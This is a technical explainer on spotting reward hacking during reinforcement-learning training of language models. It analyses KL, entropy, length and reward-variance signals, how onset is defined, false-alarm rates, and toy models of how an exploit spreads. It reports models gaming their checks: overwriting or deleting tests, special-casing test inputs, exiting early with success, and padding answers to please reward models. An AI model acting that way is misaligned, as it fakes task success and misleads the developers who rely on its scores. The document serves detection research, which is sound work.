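# Early warning signs of reward hacking in reinforcement learning training runs

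## Reward hacking and the quantities a training run reports

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system raises its measured reward without getting better at the task, or while getting worse at it. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a scoring rule turns the action into a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already follow instructions, to improve its code, its mathematics and the usefulness of its answers. The reward only approximates what the developers want, and under enough optimisation a higher reward no longer indicates a better result. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

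Reward hacking is hard to notice during a training run because it raises the reward, which is the number people watch most. But a run also reports other numbers at every step, such as how far the model has drifted from its starting point, how varied its output is, and how long its answers are. Engineers already use these to judge the health of a run, but that doesn't mean they can also use them to detect reward hacking.

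### One training step

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples one or more responses to each, and a scorer gives every response a reward. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response did than expected. It adjusts the policy's weights to raise the probability of tokens in responses that did better than expected and lower it for tokens in those that did worse. The updated policy responds to the next batch of prompts, and a run repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

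The common algorithms differ in where "expected" comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in the response, and the advantage A is the outcome minus that prediction. PPO also limits how far one update can go. If ρ is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, PPO maximises

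min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where ε is a small number such as 0.2 and "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the gradient drops to zero once an update has already moved a token far enough in the desired direction.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

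A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight responses to a coding prompt pass the tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failing one roughly −0.6. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

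Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses get the same score, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A single success among sixteen responses gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each success gets 1 when half of the responses succeed. GRPO reinforces the lone success just as strongly if it was an exploit, meaning a behaviour that earns reward without doing the task.

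### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that the run optimises. The true reward is the quality that the developer wants the score to measure.

In coding, the proxy is usually a set of tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which the proxy and true rewards can differ. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. It can edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True, and the true reward is 1 if the expression equals the target and obeys the rules. An honest solution earns both rewards. A model can also overwrite the test so that it always returns True, and the paper defines a hack as earning the proxy reward without the true one. One seven-billion-parameter model was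 fine-tuned on examples of which about 1.2% were hacks, then trained with reinforcement learning. It hacked in 96.3% of its final test responses, nearly always by removing the check. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also lists deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status as ways to hack.

No test can certify that an answer is helpful, so developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model's score serves as a proxy for helpfulness, and a policy can often raise it by padding its answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with PPO on open-ended questions. Its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 while the reward rose by 0.82. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, the reward rose by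 only 0.02, about 2% of the total gain. On technical questions from Stack Exchange the share was 53%, so how much of the gain comes from longer answers varies between tasks.

This case is also harder to judge, because longer answers can be better answers. Simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 58% of the time. But when Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the figure was still 56%, and they warn that the judges may favour length. These figures are not enough to determine how much the extra 130 tokens increased the true reward.

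Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this difficulty into a formula. They treat the score from a language-model judge as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise.

One study defines hacking as a period in which the expected bias term rises while the expected true reward stays level or falls. An ordinary run logs only the sum of the two. To measure them separately, the study used a proxy reward made by adding a fixed bonus for a known quirk, such as self-praise, to a clean judge's score. The gap between the proxy and the clean score shows how much reward the quirk is earning. Experiments on warning signs all need some stand-in for the true reward, such as a clean judge, a stronger reward model or hidden tests. Engineers running real training jobs often have no stand-in that is practical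 to run at every step, which is why the quantities a run already logs attract so much interest.

### What the run logs

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed and repaired runs on one or a few GPUs, is a fair guide to how practitioners read these quantities. It is one of the few sources that give numbers with their advice, though Verma offers them as starting points and tells readers to measure their own.

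KL divergence measures drift. Before training begins, the engineer freezes a copy of the model, the reference policy. If p(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to a response y, and q(y) the probability under the reference policy, then

KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. Nobody can enumerate those, so in practice the software averages log p(y) − log q(y) over the responses it has just sampled. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A response that the current policy produces e (about 2.7) times as readily as the reference policy contributes 1 nat to the average. Some logs give KL per response and others per token, and the difference is large: 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer.

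According to Lambert, a very large KL can indicate a bug or a broken model. Verma interprets a sudden spike as the policy moving sharply away from its base, often because of hacking or instability, and suggests a ceiling of about 0.5. Some drift is expected, since a policy has to change to improve. Many runs also subtract a multiple of KL from the objective to keep the policy near its starting point. Liu and colleagues drop that term when a fixed rule checks the answers. They reason that a learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, a limit that doesn't apply to a rule. Dropping the term saves the compute needed to run the reference policy, but it can leave the run with no KL to log.

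Policy entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. At each position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary, and the log reports the average over positions, again in nats. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 1.5 tokens; at 0.05 the output is close to deterministic. Verma calls this the most predictive panel on the dashboard and advises stepping in when it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps.

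Low entropy may not be specific to reward hacking. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that falling entropy does not depend on any particular algorithm or implementation trick. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself reduces the variety of a model's outputs, because maximising expected reward concentrates the policy on few outcomes even when several are equally good. If these papers are right, entropy should fall in healthy runs too.

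Growth in response length, measured in tokens, has several possible explanations. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO can itself cause the growth during mathematics training that is often taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The algorithm divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. In training against human preferences, growth more often suggests padding, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes the growth to the reward model's bias where there is a reward model, and to inefficient reasoning where a rule checks the answer.

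A response-length curve alone rarely shows whether a model is elaborating usefully or exploiting the reward. In the legal and financial tasks of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900 whichever model did the scoring, and the paper acknowledges that its data cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. Hacks can also shorten answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a run on a single bad training example that rewarded bare final answers. Average length fell from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20, and accuracy on several benchmarks dropped afterwards.

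Mean reward is the average proxy reward over the batch, in the scorer's units. Engineers take a rise as progress, but a hack can raise mean reward without improving performance on the intended task.

Logs do not always distinguish within-group variance, the spread of rewards among responses to one prompt, from batch variance, the spread over all responses in the step. With groups of equal size, batch variance equals the average within-group variance plus the variance of the prompts' mean rewards. If the policy always solves half its prompts and never solves the rest, the batch standard deviation is 0.5, which looks healthy, but the within-group variance is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Verma reads a group spread near zero as a sign that there will be no gradient, whatever the mean reward. It does not show whether the responses are all right, all wrong, or all using an exploit that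 never fails.

Measuring reward model disagreement requires scoring each response with several reward models. Disagreement is usually the standard deviation of their scores, in reward units, after putting the models on a common scale. The idea follows from the limit that Liu and colleagues describe. Separately trained models should give similar scores to responses like those in their training data and different scores to unfamiliar ones, so rising disagreement would mean that the policy has moved to responses where the scores are less reliable. However, models that share a bias towards length will all favour padded responses, so disagreement can stay low even as padding increases. Lambert lists such ensembles among the remedies for over-optimisation, in which proxy reward keeps rising while quality peaks and then declines.

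### Hacking, collapse and convergence

These numbers are hard to interpret mainly because three different events look similar on a dashboard. In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. In collapse, both rewards fall because the policy has degenerated into repetition, nonsense or empty output. In convergence, both level off because the model has learned what it can from its prompts.

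| Event | Proxy reward | True reward | Within-group variance | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Rises | Flat or falls | Shrinks once the exploit works on most prompts | Often falls |
| Collapse | Falls | Falls | Often near zero | Often near zero |
| Convergence | Flat | Flat | Near zero on solved prompts | Often low |

Only the true-reward column distinguishes a hack from ordinary improvement, and a normal dashboard lacks it. The same distinction applies to single prompts, and a batch average can hide a hack that affects only a few of them. Engineers also use the term "entropy collapse", which adds to the confusion because it means only that entropy has dropped, which may happen without any loss of reward.

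A single run can go from reward hacking to collapse. Verma trained a search agent on a reward that summed five terms, one for correct answers and the others for good habits such as grounding answers in retrieved text. Each term was scored independently, so the agent could earn points for the habits while answering wrongly. By step 1,000 the agent was hacking the reward, with a training score near 0.50 even though exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Around step 1,302 response length rose sharply and the output degenerated, and after Verma doubled the length limit the same thing happened at step 1,416. An alarm at step 1,250 would have come about fifty steps before the first collapse, but at least 250 steps after the hacking began.

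Verma reports that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The reward curve does not break in a hack, so this figure applies to collapse, not hacking. Warnings of hacking should instead be timed relative to its onset, the step at which hacking counts as having begun. Researchers define onset differently, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the step at which hacking becomes dominant varies substantially even between repeated runs.

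A signal can lead the onset of reward hacking, moving while there is still time to intervene; coincide with it, confirming a hack already under way; or lag behind it. A signal can also move when no hack follows, and one that does so in every healthy run is useless as a warning, however early it moves. For KL divergence, entropy, length, the mean and spread of rewards, and reward model disagreement, we need to know whether the evidence shows that each one leads, coincides or lags, and how often it gives false alarms.

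## How a warning signal is scored: onset, lead time and false alarms

Most researchers date the onset of hacking by the hack rate, the share of sampled responses at a training step that use an exploit, but their thresholds differ widely. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) sets the threshold at successful hacks on more than 2% of episodes (complete attempts at a task). *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) requires a hack rate of 25% at two evaluations in a row. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half of all responses.

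Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, count a model as hacking once its hacks outnumber its honest correct answers. The hack rate needed to meet this threshold is lower on harder tasks, and 10% may be enough on problems the model almost never solves. They also count a model as hacking if its share of correct answers falls below half the starting model's, so the label also covers some cases of collapse.

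Wang and colleagues place the onset at a step where the proxy reward exceeds the clean judge's score by a set margin and the planted quirk appears in a set share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. In one run, the twelve results lay within 4 steps of each other. In another, where the model only slowly learned to write in three-part structures, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so a claimed lead of 40 steps in that run would mean very little.

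A low threshold catches hacking early but can also be crossed by chance. For example, if a policy hacks in a steady 1% of its responses, about one in twenty batches of 256 will contain six or more hacks by chance and exceed a 2% threshold. Over a few dozen steps, the run will probably cross the threshold even though the policy hasn't changed. Requiring the rate to exceed the threshold at two consecutive checks guards against this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study of policies that learn to fool a language-model judge, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) require a rise of at least five percentage points over the starting level at two consecutive checks. Measuring from the starting level keeps the judge's initial mistakes from counting as hacks. Halving the required rise and accepting a single check still increased the number of onsets in their 24 core runs from 9 to 12.

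The hack rate also doesn't show whether the model has got worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical account of training in which hacking can grow while correctness is still improving, with correctness falling only later. One could instead date the onset from the peak in the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained against a weak judge reached its best quality score at step 200, while one trained against a stronger judge kept improving to the last checkpoint. But in the same medical setting, a stronger panel of judges rejected about 39% of the rubric items that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, even early on, and that share then rose by about 25 percentage points. One could therefore defend dating the onset either to almost the beginning of training or to step 200, and an alarm at step 100 would be late by the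 first date and early by the second.

### One alarm, several lead times

Lead time is the onset step minus the alarm step. An invented example shows how much it depends on the definition. Suppose a coding run checks its responses every 20 steps:

| Step | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 0% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 27% | 41% | 56% | 70% |
| Correct answers | 30% | 34% | 38% | 40% | 36% | 30% | 24% | 15% |

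Suppose a dashboard signal raises an alarm at step 130. For the two-part definition, assume that hacks and correct answers each earn a reward of 1 and all other responses earn 0. The reward gap then equals the hack rate, and the prevalence of hacks among high-scoring responses is the number of hacks divided by the total number of hacks and correct answers.

| Onset definition | Onset | Lead time |
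|---|---|---|
| Hack rate above 2% (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | 100 | −30 |
| Five-point rise at two checks (Lyu and colleagues) | 120 | −10 |
| Gap of 0.08 and prevalence of 15% (Wang and colleagues, loosest pair) | 120 | −10 |
| Gap of 0.12 and prevalence of 30% (Wang and colleagues, strictest pair) | 140 | +10 |
| Hack rate of 25% at two checks (Beigi and colleagues) | 140 | +10 |
| More hacks than correct answers (Wong and colleagues) | 160 | +30 |
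| Hack rate of 50% (Deng and colleagues) | 180 | +50 |

The same alarm can count as 30 steps late or 50 steps early, depending on how onset is defined. Correct answers peak at step 120, before the alarm, so an engineer who stops training at the alarm should go back to a checkpoint from around step 120.

In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, who questioned saved checkpoints about how the tests could be fooled, the warning signal crossed its threshold near step 124. That was about 40 steps before the onset of frequent hacking at step 164, but after the model had begun to lose ability, since its pass rate on the complete tests had peaked near step 100.

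Training steps also differ between studies, so forty steps of warning in one may not be as useful as forty in another. Lyu and colleagues sample 256 responses per step and use a learning rate of one millionth. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by a company that sells training services, samples 128 and uses a learning rate a hundred times higher. A lead time shorter than the interval between checks can't really be measured.

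### What counts as a false alarm

If entropy drops at step 50 and hacking begins at step 400, few people would call the drop a warning. A fair test therefore fixes a window in advance, say 100 steps, and counts an alarm as correct only if hacking begins within that many steps after it. Long windows can make a signal look more reliable than it is. If the window is as long as the run, a rule that always raises an alarm at step 1 will be scored as correct in every run where hacking occurs.

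There are two ways to count the errors. The step-level false-alarm rate is the share of checks in clean stretches of training that set off an alarm. The run-level rate is the share of clean runs with at least one alarm. Engineers mostly care about the run-level rate, because one alarm is enough to make somebody stop and look, and it can be far higher than the step-level rate. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 checks is

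1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

so 63% of clean runs set off an alarm. Keeping the run-level rate at 10% would take a step-level rate of about 0.1%. And a dashboard has several panels. Five independent signals with 100 checks each would produce a false alarm in more than 99% of clean runs.

Readings of a real signal are correlated from step to step, so if entropy is low at step 80, it will probably be low at step 81. False alarms therefore cluster, and fewer runs have one than the formula predicts. The correlation also makes the usual remedy, waiting for several bad readings in a row, less effective. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, the chance of two in a row would be one in ten thousand. But when a signal changes slowly, the second reading adds little new evidence.

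Some runs end too early to be scored. Prime Intellect rewarded a small model for slipping an unrelated word into its stories and counted the steps until half of the responses contained it. With the word "Tuesday", the share had reached 47.7% when the run stopped at step 100. Under a 50% definition, this run would not count as hacked, but its curve makes it a poor example of a clean run. An alarm at step 90 could not be scored as right or wrong with a 100-step window, because the run ended ten steps later.

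Statisticians call a run censored if it ends, here at step 100, before any hacking has begun, because the onset would come later, if at all. Excluding censored runs biases the sample towards early onsets. If they are instead counted as clean, alarms that correctly warned of later hacking are scored as false. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset, which lowers the mean but doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the runs hack by then.

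### How many alarms are right

Even a good warning signal gives mostly false alarms if hacking is rare enough. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs hack, and that the signal goes off in 80% of those runs and 10% of the clean ones. It gives 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so about 47% of its alarms are correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common hacking is. If only one run in a hundred hacks, about one in thirteen of the detector's alarms is correct. Hacking is much more common in experiments designed to produce it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, hacking occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard prompts with planted exploits. At that rate, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms in a planted-loophole experiment therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary training. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate carry over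 somewhat better, though they also change with the task and the model.

Whether 47% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. If it leads someone to read fifty responses, the alarm is well worth having despite nine wasted readings in a hundred runs. If it halts the job automatically, nine needless halts could easily do more damage than the hacks.

Small samples make all of these rates uncertain. A signal with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still stay silent through 30 clean runs about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). If a signal gives no false alarms in 30 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 9.5%, the value of r at which (1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05. With ten clean runs and no false alarms, the limit is 26%, and with three it is 63%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs without a false alarm, which few groups can afford to train for this purpose.

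Runs that share a starting policy are also not fully independent. The 33 main runs that Lyu and colleagues started from policies with planted exploits used only three such policies, so the researchers repeated part of their analysis treating each starting policy, rather than each run, as the unit. Hundreds of checkpoints from a handful of runs are not fully independent either.

### Control runs

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires runs without reward hacking. Wang and colleagues compare automatic detectors on six runs, all of which involved hacking. Their scores usefully measure how far a detector's estimate of the onset is from the actual onset, but they can't show how often it would flag a healthy run. Detecting hacking in all six runs would also be weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a detector that catches only 61% of hacks would do so 5% of the time.

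The most informative control removes only the loophole. Wong and colleagues train the same model on the same coding problems without it, using ten random seeds per setting. Performance still improves in those runs, so the monitored metrics should change even without hacking. If entropy falls just as fast there as in the hacking runs, the fall comes from learning rather than hacking.

However, removing the loophole changes the rewards, so runs where the model had the loophole but didn't exploit it are a useful second control. They show whether the signal responds to hacking itself or just to training in an environment with a loophole.

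Control runs also help to show whether a hack did damage, since the true reward can level off either because of a hack or because training has converged. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains control runs on an exact reward and defines damage as how far the true reward falls below theirs. By this measure, a hack can do damage even while the true reward is still rising, because it rises faster in the control runs.

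A badly matched control can make a signal look perfect. The research group EleutherAI tried to predict from early checkpoints which exploits a model would come to use in more than 10% of its responses, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. The best method separated all 6 cases where an exploit emerged from all 10 where it didn't. But only 2 of those 10 came from the model that had trained on exploits. The other 8 came from models trained on quite different data, and EleutherAI warns that the task mainly required telling the models apart. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

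Researchers call a run "clean" when they find none of the exploits they looked for. Lyu and colleagues search for 14 known patterns and note that larger policies may find others. An alarm in a clean run is therefore worth investigating before it is counted as false.

### Thresholds chosen afterwards

It is easy to find a threshold that makes a signal appear to lead once the full curves are visible. For example, suppose a signal and a hack rate both rise linearly from their minimum at step 100 to their maximum at step 200. If the alarm threshold is 20% of the signal's range and onset is defined as 50% of the hack rate's range, the alarm comes at step 120 and onset at step 150. The signal appears to lead by 30 steps, although neither curve moves before the other.

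Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling their alarm threshold of 0.35 descriptive and reporting that nearby thresholds give the same order. The lockstep artefact probably explains little of their 40-step lead, because the alarm and onset thresholds are at similar relative heights. The alarm threshold is about 32% of the way from the signal's baseline to its plateau, and the onset threshold is about 38% of the maximum hack rate. But they set the alarm threshold using the same runs on which they measured the lead, so they have not shown how it would perform on new runs.

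In *What Broke & Why*, Verma advises engineers to set a threshold for each signal before the run and act when the signal crosses it. This removes the temptation to adjust the threshold later, but it doesn't ensure that the threshold is a good one. That requires choosing it on one set of runs and testing it on another.

Lyu and colleagues come close to doing this. Their predictor, exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. They calculate it by multiplying how often the policy produces the exploit by how often the judge accepts it and by the number of responses. The lowest exposure at which any exploit took over in their core runs was 1.92. Because this threshold came from those runs, they can't test whether exploits below it take over. The threshold correctly predicted whether hacking would occur in eight of nine runs against held-out judges. Before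 ten further runs, they also recorded time windows for the onset. All nine onsets of a correctly predicted exploit fell inside these windows, although the six in one batch came well before the middle of the window.

### Two curves that rise together

A high correlation between a signal and the hack rate is weak evidence that the signal is a useful warning. In the invented run above, the hack rate rises at every check, so the step counter has a perfect rank correlation with it, but the step counter also rises in every clean run. KL divergence and response length often rise during training too, so either can correlate with hacking for the same reason.

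Beigi and colleagues raise this worry about shared time trends and partly address it. They group checkpoints by current hack rate and find that, within a group, a higher signal goes with more hacking 20 steps later. The signal therefore helps predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate predicts. But among checkpoints that hardly hack yet, the later ones are likely to both have a higher signal and be closer to onset. A stricter test would compare different runs at the same step.

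Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, does exactly this. It models the hazard, meaning the chance that hacking begins at step t in a run that has stayed clean until then. In the common Cox model,

hazard(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx),

where h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all runs, x is the predictor and β is its effect. When one run begins to hack at step 150, the method compares its x with that of every run still clean at step 150. All of them have trained for the same time, so a drift common to all runs cancels out. Censored runs count as clean up to their last step and then leave the comparison, and nobody has to invent an onset for them.

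Lyu and colleagues fitted such a model with the logarithm of exposure as x. A 2.7-fold increase in exposure multiplied the hazard by 10.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 58.8, which is wide because the model was fitted to 12 onsets. Since one exploit tends to crowd out the rest, they treated the other exploits in a run as censored once one became dominant. Exposure is a forecast made before training, so testing a dashboard signal would instead require x to be the signal's value at step t. Published work that does this for entropy or KL is hard to find.

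Change-point detection asks a different question: when did a stream of numbers stop behaving as before? Its classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + log( f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ) ) ).

Here f₀(x) is the probability of a reading x before the change and f₁(x) the probability after it. The total grows when readings fit f₁ better than f₀, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, gives the standard guarantee that with h = log γ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ readings. A higher h means fewer false alarms but later detection. If false alarms came at random, with an average wait of 1,000 steps, a third of clean 400-step runs would have at least one.

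Because of this trade-off, detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes this comparison for a related problem, detecting the token at which a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a learned version of CUSUM raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after onset, while a simpler detector took 31. The shorter delay is measured only on the onsets that the learned version caught, so the comparison should also include the share it missed.

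CUSUM is hard to apply to reward hacking. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that likelihood-based methods fit poorly where the only signal is something like a reward trace, because the distributions before and after the change, f₀ and f₁, are unknown. The paper uses change-point detection to find shifts in the environment, but in reward hacking the policy can change while the environment stays the same. A bigger difficulty is that a healthy run has no stable baseline. Entropy and length can drift from the first step, so a detector that expects a constant level will flag ordinary learning as a change. Correcting for this means first subtracting the usual drift, which has to be estimated from control runs.

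## Theory: what a simple model of learning predicts for each signal

To distinguish a hack from ordinary drift, an engineer needs to know how and when a hack should change each signal. A model with only two behaviours gives a rough prediction. In this model, a share h of the policy's responses use an exploit and earn a reward of 1. The other responses earn 0, as they would on problems the policy can't yet solve honestly.

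### How an exploit spreads

The odds of an exploit are h/(1 − h), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds suit rare behaviours because they measure proportional growth. A rise from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by the same amount as a rise from 1% to about 9%.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyse an idealised training step. The new policy maximises the expected advantage minus β times its KL divergence from the previous policy, so a larger β means a smaller step. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(A/β), where A is its advantage, and rescales the total to 1. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, an exploit has an advantage of 1 − h and every other response has −h. The gap between them is always 1, so every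 step multiplies the odds by the same factor. The log-odds then rise at a constant rate c per step, and

h(t) = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − h₀)/h₀) e^(−ct) ),

where h₀ is the starting share. The exploit spreads exponentially while it is rare and levels off as it takes over.

We can take the numbers from a real run. *Steering RL Training* describes experiments in which a loophole let a four-billion-parameter model overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, the model hacked, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. It discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked about 79% of the time on evaluation problems.

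Setting h₀ to 0.09% and having h reach 50% at step 80 gives c ≈ 0.088, so the odds double about every eight steps. The share of responses that use the exploit passes 1% near step 28, 5% near step 46 and 79% near step 95, so it stays below 5% for more than half of the first 80 steps. The real run fixes only two points on this curve, so it doesn't test the shape between them.

### How the update rule changes the early phase

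GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which here is √(h(1 − h)), so the gap between the two advantages becomes 1/√(h(1 − h)). This gap is about 33 at h = 0.09% and 2 at h = 50%. In the idealised model, the log-odds of a rare exploit therefore rise fastest at the start.

But that calculation assumes unlimited responses per prompt. In a group of 16, the smallest standard deviation above zero is about 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies an advantage by at most about 4. The log-odds then rise about twice as fast at the start as they do at 50%, rather than 17 times as fast.

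Plain gradient steps have the opposite effect. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* simulates a policy with one adjustable score per action and updates each score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. With two behaviours, the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to h(1 − h), because the policy rarely samples a rare behaviour and so rarely reinforces it. The log-odds rise about 280 times more slowly at h = 0.09% than at h = 50%.

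GRPO's normalisation only partly removes this slow start. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the gradient keeps a factor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. At h = 0.09%, growth is therefore about 17 times slower than at 50%. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) also derives a slow start for a simplified GRPO, in which each step multiplies the odds by e raised to a power that contains p(1 − p).

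The following table gives the timing under each rule, with every curve starting at 0.09% and reaching 50% at step 80.

| Update rule | h passes 1% | h passes 5% | Steps from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant log-odds rate | 28 | 46 | 34 |
| Idealised GRPO, unlimited samples | 7 | 21 | 59 |
| Idealised GRPO, groups of 16 | 22 | 38 | 42 |
| Plain gradient | 72 | 78 | 2 |
| Plain gradient with GRPO's normalisation | 56 | 70 | 10 |

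A detector that only notices an exploit at 5% would therefore give anywhere from 2 to 59 steps of warning before it reaches 50%.

Two papers provide some indirect evidence for a constant rate. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts during training. In all 13 settings, a straight line typically explained more than 70% of the variation over time. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it should also change roughly linearly. For a rare behaviour, log-probability and log-odds are nearly equal. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) similarly found that the dominant part of the weight update changes linearly, in experiments on 13 models and 10 algorithms.

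However, the fixed texts came from the base model, so they would mostly contain things the model already did often. They therefore provide little information about an exploit that appears in one response in a thousand.

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow starts to the optimiser's momentum and its use of slightly outdated samples. The paper's equations describe the whole policy by its expected reward and fit the training curves of three models on school mathematics with an R² of at least 0.91. But expected reward doesn't distinguish hacks from honest successes, and the equations describe the approach to a plateau rather than the growth of a rare behaviour. They are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary learning than to the discovery of an exploit.

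### What each signal does as the exploit spreads

Under the constant rate, h determines all of the signals. The smallest KL divergence from the starting policy that allows a shift from h₀ to h is

h log(h/h₀) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − h₀)).

A policy reaches this minimum if the only change in its responses is that exploits become more common. Behavioural entropy is the entropy over the two behaviours, −h log h − (1 − h) log(1 − h).

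| Step | h | Rise in mean reward | Variance h(1 − h) | Behavioural entropy (nats) | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 28 | 1% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 46 | 5% | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.199 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 50% | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 2.8 |
| 95 | 79% | 0.789 | 0.166 | 0.514 | 5.0 |
| 114 | 95% | 0.949 | 0.048 | 0.199 | 6.5 |

None of these signals changes before h does, because each is calculated from h. A signal can give a warning only if its change is distinguishable from its own noise while h is still below the onset threshold.

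At step 46, behavioural entropy has reached 29% of its peak and variance 19%, while mean reward has made only 5% of its eventual rise and KL about 2%. Variance and behavioural entropy then keep rising until h passes one half, so a later fall in either only confirms that the hack has already taken over. Variance is also the same when h is 5% as when it is 95%, so a single reading can't show whether the exploit is just starting or nearly universal.

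The rise in mean reward is easier to see when honest responses earn less. If they earn q on average, the rise is (h − h₀)(1 − q). With q = 0.3, mean reward has risen by 0.034 at step 46, when about 5% of responses use the exploit, but chance alone moves the average of 256 binary rewards by about 0.03. If the policy can't solve the problems honestly, the same 5% produces about 13 rewarded responses in a batch that used to have almost none. Plotting mean reward separately for the hardest prompts should therefore reveal an exploit sooner than plotting the overall average.

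Geodesic also simulated a policy that could earn a reward of 0.8 on average by honest work or 1 by hacking. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest solution first and moved to the hack later. Even a complete switch raises mean reward by only 0.2, and it happens when the run appears to be converging.

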